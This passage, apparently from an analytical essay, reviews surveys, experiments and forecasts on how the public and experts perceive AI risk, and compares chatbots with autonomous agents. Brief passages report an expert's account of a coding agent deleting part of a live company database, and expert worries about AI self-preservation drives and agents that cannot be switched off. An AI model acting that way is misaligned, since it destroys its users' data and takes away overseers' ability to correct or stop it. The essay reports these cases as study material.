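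This rise in concern counts against the simplest version of the idea that the framing misled people, which is that friendly conversation lulled the public. It doesn't show that conversation frightened people, either. In July 2023 only 18 percent of US adults had ever used ChatGPT. For those users to account for the whole 14-point rise, nearly four in five of them would have had to become more concerned than excited within months. More likely, most people were reacting to what they had heard about AI. The share who had heard "a lot" about it grew from 26 to 33 percent over the same period, and in the spring of 2023 prominent researchers and executives warned publicly that AI might threaten humanity. Pew's figures can't separate the effect of those warnings from the effect of seeing what ChatGPT could do.

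The share of adults who used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent by February 2026, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed. So on average, mass use of a question-answering product had little effect on how worried the public was.

A second series shows a slightly different trend. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Familiarity might have reassured some people for a while. But Gallup's figures begin in 2023, after the chatbot arrived, so they can't show how its arrival affected opinion. The two questions also differ, since someone can feel more concerned than excited about a technology and still think it does as much good as harm.

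Both organisations found a sharp change among adults under 30, who use chatbots most. In Gallup's surveys, the share of this group who thought AI did more harm than good was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over. If using chatbots made people complacent about AI, adults under 30 should be the most complacent group.

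Many Americans also feared AI before ChatGPT was released. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank et al., 2026) cites a nationally representative US survey from 2021 in which 51 percent thought AI might harm them personally and 65 percent thought it might harm future generations. Fiction may be the source of this fear, but surveys that measure only how worried people are can't confirm it.

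None of this rules out a weaker effect. Worry might have risen even further if people had first met language models as agents with access to their bank accounts. A general question about concern also doesn't measure which dangers people are concerned about. The chatbot could have shifted their worry from bad actions towards bad answers without changing how much they worried.

### What people fear

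For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked people what effect they expected AI to have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. The organisers chose respondents at random instead of letting them sign up (a probability sample). They also grouped respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month: never, once to a few times (light), or many times to almost every day (heavy). The table gives the share who expected a negative effect.

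| Area | All adults | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 39% | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 57% | 50% | 49% |

These figures come from 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. The percentages for the 253 non-users could be off by about eight points either way because the group is small.

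Heavy users were much less pessimistic about AI's overall effect on the country, but they were just as worried about privacy and jobs as people who never used it. Their milder overall view therefore doesn't come from expecting these two problems to go away. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like AI may use it more, and we can't tell which from a single survey. People did expect some benefits. In the spring, 57 percent of adults thought AI would help medical research and 16 percent thought it would hurt it.

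Other surveys found the same main fears. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 percent of US adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Among people who don't use chatbots, 54 percent said concern about personal information was a major reason, and 45 percent said the same of distrust of the answers. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Gallup found that 79 percent expected this over the next ten years. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports similar pessimism about jobs in a survey of 37 countries.

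Some of these fears fit a machine that only answers questions. False information is the most obvious danger of such a machine, and people who type personal details into a text box naturally worry about privacy. Fears about jobs are harder to classify. A worker may imagine software that does the job from start to finish, or one colleague with a chatbot doing the work of three, and the survey questions didn't distinguish between the two.

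The surveys also recorded only the fears included in their questions. None of Annenberg's 13 areas concerns AI systems that act without permission or escape human control, so respondents could not report that worry. Many people do report such fears when asked. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48 percent of US adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. People tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, nearly half of respondents accepted a danger that is hard to infer from picturing AI as a machine that answers homework questions.

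People also seem to judge chatbots more favorably than they judge "AI". In a Pew survey, 30 percent of all US adults said using chatbots helps their productivity and 5 percent said it hurts (most of the rest don't use them). In Britain, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults specifically about AI chatbots in December 2025. Seventy-seven percent were enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70 percent were worried about the risks. More people expected chatbots to do net good than net harm, the opposite of the balance on the American question about society.

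The British figures probably overstate the enthusiasm. Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 92.7 percent of their sample had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos poll for the BBC found that 58 percent of the British public had. The contrast between "chatbots" and "AI" would be more convincing if one survey had asked a random half of its sample about "chatbots" and the other half the same question about "AI". The current evidence suggests that many people don't see the chatbot they use as representative of the AI they worry about.

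### Using AI and letting it decide

In the question-answering framing, a person decides what to do with each answer. Surveys show that most people, including many who use AI all the time, want a person to keep making that decision.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026. Seventy-two percent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, and 27 percent used AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patients have a procedure first. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent didn't want AI involved at all. More people would let AI assist as long as it didn't make the final decision, with 34 percent allowing this for hiring and 26 percent for parole.

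The Rutgers survey used a nonprobability sample of people who take online surveys. The researchers weighted the results to match the population on age, education, internet use and several other traits, but weighting can't correct for a trait they didn't measure, such as a taste for new technology. This may partly explain why their figure for AI use is so much higher than Pew's 49 percent, though Pew asked only about chatbots and did so five months earlier. The problem affects the result on final decisions less, because if people who take online surveys are unusually comfortable with AI, a sample of the whole public would probably be even less willing to put it in charge.

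A probability sample gives much the same result for healthcare. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) asked 3,488 US adults about eight tasks. For each task, people could accept AI working alone, accept it with a final human review, or reject it. Twenty-six percent would let AI translate for a patient on its own, and another 52 percent would accept it with human review. Only 5 percent would let AI decide insurance claims on its own, and 46 percent wanted it to have no part in the decision. Support for AI working alone therefore depends heavily on the task. People will give up the human check where a mistake seems minor or easy to notice, which resembles Karnofsky's 2011 prediction that people would let software act only once they trusted it.

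These answers reflect what people want AI to be allowed to do rather than what they think it can do. Someone who refuses to let AI decide parole cases has evidently imagined that it could. So the public seems to treat the line between answering and deciding as a rule that institutions should follow, and people can want that rule while understanding the technology accurately.

The accuracy of this view is doubtful. The Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48 percent, about what they would get by guessing if everyone had to choose. Daily users averaged 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 percent of all adults. People could therefore use AI for years and still have a mistaken picture of it, though a low score on 12 general statements doesn't show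 which mistake they are making.

### Agents that act for people

Someone could easily reject AI that makes decisions about people, as in hiring or parole, but welcome an agent that acts for its user, such as by booking a flight. There are few good surveys about agents that buy, book or send messages for their users.

Yam and colleagues come closest with a representative sample, because two of their tasks, scheduling and prescription refills, result in an appointment or a supply of medicine instead of text. A solid majority was open to AI scheduling, but the largest group wanted a human to do the final review. Fifty-nine percent of lower-income adults and 86 percent of upper-income adults were open to AI handling refills. The question was about AI in the healthcare system, however, and people might feel differently about an agent that takes instructions from them.

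Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, surveyed 200 US adults in April 2026 about agents that take the initiative, such as one that sends an alert when an elderly parent falls and one that monitors a hospital patient's emotions and tells the care team about distress. They described each situation with a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a robot under remote human control. Participants were far more likely to be glad that such a service existed for others than to want it for themselves. That might reflect caution, or it might be that most of them did not need the service at the time. Participants were also told to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human, which removed one of the main reasons to object to it. Because the participants were paid volunteers and none of the agents spent money, the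 survey offers little evidence about attitudes toward agents that shop or book travel.

The available figures on those come mostly from market research, such as the Expedia research mentioned earlier, which found few travellers comfortable with AI bookings. Expedia has a commercial interest in how people book travel, so the result is a rough indication at best, but it points in the same direction as the academic surveys.

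If the public has barely pictured agents, these answers may change quickly once it does. People asked about an unfamiliar product have to imagine it, and one bad purchase by an agent, or a hundred good ones, could outweigh what they imagined.

### Describing an assistant as autonomous

Surveys can't show whether a person's picture of AI causes their judgment of its risks. People who think of the Terminator may worry about AI because of the film, or the film may come to mind because they were already worried. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people different descriptions of AI and then asking everyone the same questions.

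Pauketat and colleagues ran four such experiments with 2,702 US adults from Prolific. Everyone read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that, like an ordinary chatbot, does calculations, solves problems, and searches for and summarises information. In the first experiment, half the participants read that Corion could never turn itself on and did not act independently. The other half read that it could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently. For example, a cool breeze lowers the room's temperature, and Corion switches itself on and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing its arithmetic.

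On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the first Corion's autonomy at 12 and the second's at 75, so the descriptions had the intended effect. The researchers then measured perceived harm by asking people how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, with three statements about AI in general, such as that it may harm future generations. Those who had read about the autonomous Corion scored about half a point higher.

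Researchers often express such a difference as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here the effect was small (d = 0.28). If answers follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the one who read about the autonomous Corion will give the higher harm score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

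The second experiment varied sentience, the capacity to feel, and left autonomy out. The third and fourth varied both, so some people read about an assistant that acted by itself but felt nothing, and others read about one that felt things but couldn't act by itself. Pauketat and colleagues report that the description explained 1 percent of the variation in people's answers in the third experiment and 0.3 percent in the fourth. The table shows these results as approximate values of d, calculated with the standard formula d = 2√(F/df), where F is the test statistic and df is roughly the number of participants.

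| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of autonomy on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 254 | d = 0.28 (p = .025) | None detected (p = .335) |
| Third | 741 | d ≈ 0.24 (p = .001) | None detected (p = .401) |
| Fourth | 1,451 | d ≈ 0.11 (p = .043) | None detected (p = .936) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the description had no effect. Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments, so the effect is probably real, but it was smallest in the largest experiment. The average effect across the three, weighted by number of participants, is about 0.16.

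The paper also pools its four experiments in a meta-analysis, where the average effect of autonomy is much larger, at d = 0.70. But this figure averages seven outcomes, including how autonomous people thought Corion was. The first experiment found a d of 3.2 on that outcome because people had understood what they read. Quoting 0.70 as the effect of autonomy on fear of AI would overstate that effect several times over.

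Sentience affected fear less consistently. It raised perceived harm in the second experiment (d = 0.32) but not in the third or fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that changes in the news after ChatGPT may have altered how people reacted. They also suggest that people who read only about an AI's feelings may have assumed it was also independent.

The result on autonomy is the most relevant to the question-answering framing. People thought AI in general was slightly more dangerous after reading about an assistant that acted on its own than after reading about one that did the same chatbot work but did not act on its own. By the same reasoning, someone who pictures AI as a machine that waits for questions should think it slightly less dangerous than someone who pictures an agent. This effect is too small to hide the 14-point rise in Pew's series, but it could easily exist alongside it.

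The three statements about bans were a limited test of whether people's picture of AI affects what they want from the law. They measured support for banning advanced AI, including "AI-enhanced humans" and the development of sentience. A person could become more nervous about autonomous assistants without changing their mind about either. The experiment didn't include a question about whether companies should need permission before letting an agent spend money, which would have been a fairer test.

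Corion is also a poor model of a real agent. A booking agent pursues a goal its user gave it, whereas the autonomous Corion abandoned its task to follow an interest of its own. People might find an agent that keeps to its task less alarming. They might also find it more alarming, because it could empty someone's account, while Corion only read about the wind.

### Reading, chatting and the name on the screen

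Other experiments have tested whether how a chatbot is presented changes how much people trust it. Trusting its answers too much exposes people to one of the risks that the question-answering view brings to mind, though trust isn't the opposite of perceived risk.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments run in Germany in August 2025. In the first, 862 people read a news-style article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors had. Some versions stressed progress and others stressed risk, and the wording made the chatbot sound warm, precise, or neither. People trusted AI more after reading about progress, and machine-like wording increased trust further.

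In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, again with a hopeful or a worrying slant, and then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Half used "Kai", which had a human picture and a friendly manner, and the rest used "InfoBot", which had a picture of a computer chip and a terse style. This time the article's slant affected opinions of the chatbot indirectly, because the hopeful version reduced fear and less fearful people judged the chatbot more favourably. The human-like chatbot gave people a stronger sense of dealing with somebody, which improved their opinion of it.

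Wording that made a chatbot sound like a machine helped when people read about it, and features that made it seem human helped when they talked to it. This fits the idea that a chat interface encourages people to judge a program as they would a companion. But the researchers didn't assign people at random to reading or chatting, and the two experiments used different participants, articles and subjects, any of which could explain the difference. The researchers describe the effects as modest and acknowledge that their samples were probably too small to detect weak indirect effects reliably. They also loosened their rule for discarding careless answers before analysing the data, because the original rule would have removed about three quarters of the participants.

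In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) changed the picture of the technology more directly. In November 2024 they assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The first video presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. The second presented them as tools for tasks such as summarising and brainstorming, and the third as companions that might connect with people. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

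The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It increased ratings of thinking and emotion by about half a point each but didn't change ratings of bodily capacities such as tiredness. The machine and tool videos didn't change any of these ratings. People who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). People who learned how next-word prediction works felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48). This last result slightly supports the idea that a modest, mechanical picture reassures people. But Chen and colleagues didn't ask about danger, and a person can feel positive about a technology and still think it risky.

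The videos had less influence on what people did. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, with little difference between the videos (74 to 77 percent). The exception was contradictory answers, which people who had seen the machine video followed less often (57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for all participants).

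The study used low-stakes questions, on topics such as scuba diving at a sunken city, and Chen and colleagues don't know how long the effects of a video last. Some of their data suggest the effects may be short-lived. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who rated the models after working with Theta gave lower scores for thinking than those who rated them before (5.41 against 5.83). The analysis was exploratory and the result barely statistically significant, but if working through eight questions can undo part of a video's effect, years of daily use probably matter far more than any short description. Testing that would mean giving some people a chatbot and others an agent for several months, then asking both groups how dangerous they think AI is.

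## Expert risk lists, surveys and forecasts

Experts leave a better record than the public does. They publish lists of risks, and some make forecasts for specific dates, so we can check what kind of system they had in mind and whether they were right about it. Until about 2021, most experts who wrote about the dangers of language models pictured a machine that produces text.

### Harms of text

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company feared people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released these versions in stages and published the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, after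 nine months. The delay gave researchers time to study each version and the public time to become a little more skeptical of what it read.

In the meantime, OpenAI's staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people who knew little about machine learning, and it had declined by mid-May. They found no direct misuse but acknowledged that they couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

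The fear looks wrong as a judgment about GPT-2 at the time, since no visible evidence supported it. But Solaiman and colleagues also made a longer-term point that has held up better. Producing convincing text in bulk still took skill in 2019, which gave somebody a reason to build an easy-to-use public service for it. The researchers thought such a service would let unskilled people do harm, and that nobody could say when it would arrive. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers the following year.

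*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models could be too big. It cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. It also argued that internet text overrepresents dominant and often prejudiced views, and that nobody can properly document such large amounts of it. Because people tend to find meaning in fluent text, a model trained on internet text can mislead them or expose them to abuse. Apart from the environmental damage, these harms reach people through text they read.

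*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, described 21 risks in six areas and was one of the most cited lists of the period.

| Area | Risks | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The text demeans or leaves out some groups, or is worse for them |
| Information hazards | 3 | The text reveals something private or dangerous |
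| Misinformation | 3 | A reader believes false or harmful text, or acts on it |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Someone uses the model to write or sort text or code |
| Human–computer interaction | 3 | A conversation invites too much trust or reinforces a stereotype |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Wide use affects jobs, inequality or the climate |

The first five areas, with 17 of the 21 risks, concern what a model's text contains or what people do with it. The other four risks are side effects of using language models widely. None of the 21 involves a system that takes actions itself. The closest case is software that screens job applications, where an employer uses the model's output to make a decision.

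The examples are also written as questions and answers. In one, a person with a sudden headache and double vision asks whether they are in danger, and the model replies that they are probably just hungover. According to a footnote, every example assumes a human prompt and a model's response, but the risks apply to other uses too.

The DeepMind team deliberately left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, on superintelligence or on particular applications, and they called the list a snapshot that would need updating. Its omissions therefore don't show that they could imagine only a machine that answers questions. Within the limits they set, they did well. They marked all four malicious uses as anticipated rather than observed, including scams in which a model keeps up a conversation with the victim. Picturing a machine that answers questions also helped them see that a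 model that is right 99 percent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), written by some of the same researchers, distinguished "language agents", which can only output text, from "delegate agents", which act on a person's behalf. It argued that safety researchers had mostly studied delegate agents and neglected language agents, perhaps because they thought a system that only talks could do little serious harm. Kenton and colleagues disagreed, mainly because text can deceive and manipulate. They still called language agents "arguably safer", but noted that the distinction was fuzzy because somebody could connect a model's output to machinery.

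Safety researchers had been thinking about cleaning robots and video games, and turning their attention to text led them to list risks they had overlooked. Those lists were right for the language models of their day but became incomplete once developers gave the same models tools.

### What 272 experts ranked in 2025

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent list in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed every round.

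The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The table shows the top five risks without new measures.

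| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe releases) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are so close that their order means little. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. Assuming independence would make the chance of at least one catastrophe at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent.

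The individual figures may also be too high, because the experts chose to take part, rated only risks in their own fields, and mostly had no record as forecasters. The monetary threshold is also fairly low, since $100 billion spread over the world economy is much less disastrous than a million deaths. Still, the judgments have dates attached, and it should be possible to check many of them by late 2030.

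In a separate question, all the experts were asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 percent and deliberate disinformation and influence with 22.1 percent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. Text-based harms therefore remained prominent after companies began releasing agents.

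Agents are less prominent in the ranking. At least four of the 24 descriptions are about systems that act or decide for themselves: AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, AI with dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency, and "multi-agent risks", which arise when many AI systems interact. Only the last is specifically about agents, and it didn't reach the top five on either measure. No description is devoted to an ordinary agent that makes an expensive mistake while doing what its user asked.

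The experts' written comments mention agents more directly. One expert described a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database while working through its own checklist, and asked what would happen if the database held airline passenger records. Another feared losing track of "the millions of autonomous AI agents running around" while depending on them too much to switch them off. A third considered multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in themselves. That may explain why agents appear in different parts of the study, since an expert who expects agents to carry out cyberattacks can record that worry under cyberattacks.

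Saeri and colleagues took their categories from *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks from dozens of earlier frameworks. *The AI risk repository* started from a later version of Weidinger's list, partly because other researchers cited it so often. The first six groups in the Delphi study still correspond closely to Weidinger's six areas. A seventh, on failures of AI systems themselves, contains three of the four entries about systems that act. The experts in 2025 were therefore using categories based on a list of harms from text. This affected which heading a worry about agents went under, and so how visible it is in the ranking, though it probably didn't stop anyone from reporting one.

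### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about the size of the danger, which a ranking can't explain. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

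Respondents first rated how well they knew eight technical concepts, then rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The table shows slightly shortened versions of the five statements that separated the respondents most clearly.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
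|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

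People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this cluster the view of AI as a "controllable tool". The last two statements also clustered together, in a view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People with the first view generally wanted developers to build artificial general intelligence sooner.

These are tendencies, and the groups' views overlap. More than three-quarters of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, which must include many who leaned towards the tool view. The safety researchers' averages are also weak evidence, because they are all consistent with a group of only seven people.

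Many respondents didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. The following shares had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it:

- the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably pursue what people want): 33 percent
- scalable oversight (supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors): 58 percent
- instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with very different goals would all find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on): 63 percent
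- coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed): 77 percent

Only 21 percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract gives this as the share who had "heard of" it, which overstates their unfamiliarity. Some gaps in knowledge are also normal among specialists. Forty-three percent did not know empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine learning, even fairly well.

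Respondents who knew the safety concepts worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not having heard the arguments. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The 15 percent amounts to about four people, and the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with that concept accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

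### Does the picture come first?

Field's result could mean that seeing AI as a tool leads experts to think it safe, but it is just as plausible that experts who find talk of catastrophe overblown are drawn to the word "tool". People who are already worried also have more reason to read about instrumental convergence or apply for a safety fellowship. Part of the correlation comes from the wording, because believing that we can always turn AI off is already a judgment about how dangerous it is.

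Field's survey included a small experiment. Between the two rounds of ratings, each person read one of four passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions barely moved, and the differences were too small to separate from chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether opinions formed over a career can change, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of the question-answering view of language models.

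Two larger surveys by the research group AI Impacts provide better evidence. The group surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, with 738 respondents in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and 2,778 in the autumn of 2023. In both surveys, respondents were asked one version of a question about the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. For another version, which specified that this outcome would come from a human inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent.

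This can't logically be right, because a catastrophe caused by loss of control is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI. Different people answered the two versions, and respondents like round numbers, so the gap may overstate the difference. But the gap is what we would expect if experts gave higher estimates when the question described a system that nobody can stop. It resembles the small effect that Pauketat and colleagues found when they described an autonomous assistant to the public.

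The two surveys also show that ChatGPT's first year led researchers to think AI was advancing faster, but did not, on average, much change how dangerous they thought it was. The date by which respondents saw a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent.

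In the 2023 survey, 86 percent of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. Manipulation of public opinion came second, with 79 percent. Both are harms that a machine that produces text could plausibly cause. But 73 percent were as concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, so respondents weren't thinking only of bad answers.

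I think people's picture of AI and their estimate of its risk reinforce each other, and that a change in the picture has a modest effect on the estimate. Field's labels are also easy to overinterpret. An "uncontrollable agent" in that survey has drives of its own, which an agent that books flights doesn't need. An engineer who runs such agents every day could sincerely call them tools, and industry respondents did agree most with the tool statement.

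Experts are also more hopeful than the public. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 US-based AI experts and 5,410 other adults. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public, and 47 percent were more excited than concerned, compared with 11 percent. Yet more than half of each group worried that government would regulate AI too little. Experts who build AI for a living know more about it but also have an interest in its success, and Pew's figures can't show which makes them hopeful.

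### Forecasts that events have answered

Estimates of catastrophe are harder to score than forecasts of progress. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at predicting world events) for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Each side tried to persuade the other, with little success.

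The institute published a first check of their accuracy in September 2025. The participants had forecast results on three tests:

- MATH, a set of competition problems
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects
- QuALITY, questions about long passages of text

Specialists had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to three results that AI achieved by mid-2025, and superforecasters had given them 9, 7 and 20 percent. AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Both groups had thought this even less likely by then, with specialists giving it 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

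The scoring rule from the bank example gives the superforecasters −0.95 on the Olympiad and the specialists −0.84, where −1 is the worst possible score. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a probability of 2.3 percent do sometimes happen. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they are not independent because they all depended on the same underlying progress.

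All three tests consist of questions with answers. The participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, and they underestimated how quickly models would get better at answering questions. The question-answering framing can't explain that mistake, because the participants had the right kind of task in mind.

The institute found no clear relationship between how accurate forecasters were and how worried they were about extinction, so we can't use their accuracy on test scores in 2025 to decide whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

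In June 2025 the institute began a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects new forecasts every month or so. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company employees, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Its early forecasts of AI's abilities have also tended to be too low.

| Subject | What experts forecast in 2025 | What happened |
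|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 23% of experts expected AI to have largely solved it by the end of 2030 | In September 2026 AI largely solved its hardest tier |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | 14% of problems solved in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030 | A model solved 33% soon after the survey closed |

The programming forecast failed almost at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level that the median expert expected five years later. A reader pointed out that the relevant set contained only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, though not always the same one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a handful of successes can make progress look more abrupt than it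 was, but GPT-5.2's score still proved the forecast wrong.

### How long a task an agent can complete

Tests like these mostly measure answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed a measure that suits agents better, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI can complete with a given rate of success, where "length" means the time a skilled person needs. METR estimates it as follows:

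1. Skilled people carry out a range of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each takes.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t.
4. The time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent.

One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

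where h is the 50 percent horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of h. An agent that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would then succeed four times in five on 3-hour tasks.

A 3-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the agent may finish them in minutes. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily replace a person for three hours of any job, because METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, and ordinary work often has neither.

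The panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked people to forecast the longest 80 percent horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

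The public's median forecast for December was therefore already too low by early May, and the experts' would be too low as well if the record rose by 20 minutes or more in the rest of the year. The experts had reasonably extended the known trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was the average rate METR had found for 2019 to 2025, but the next model was well above that trend.

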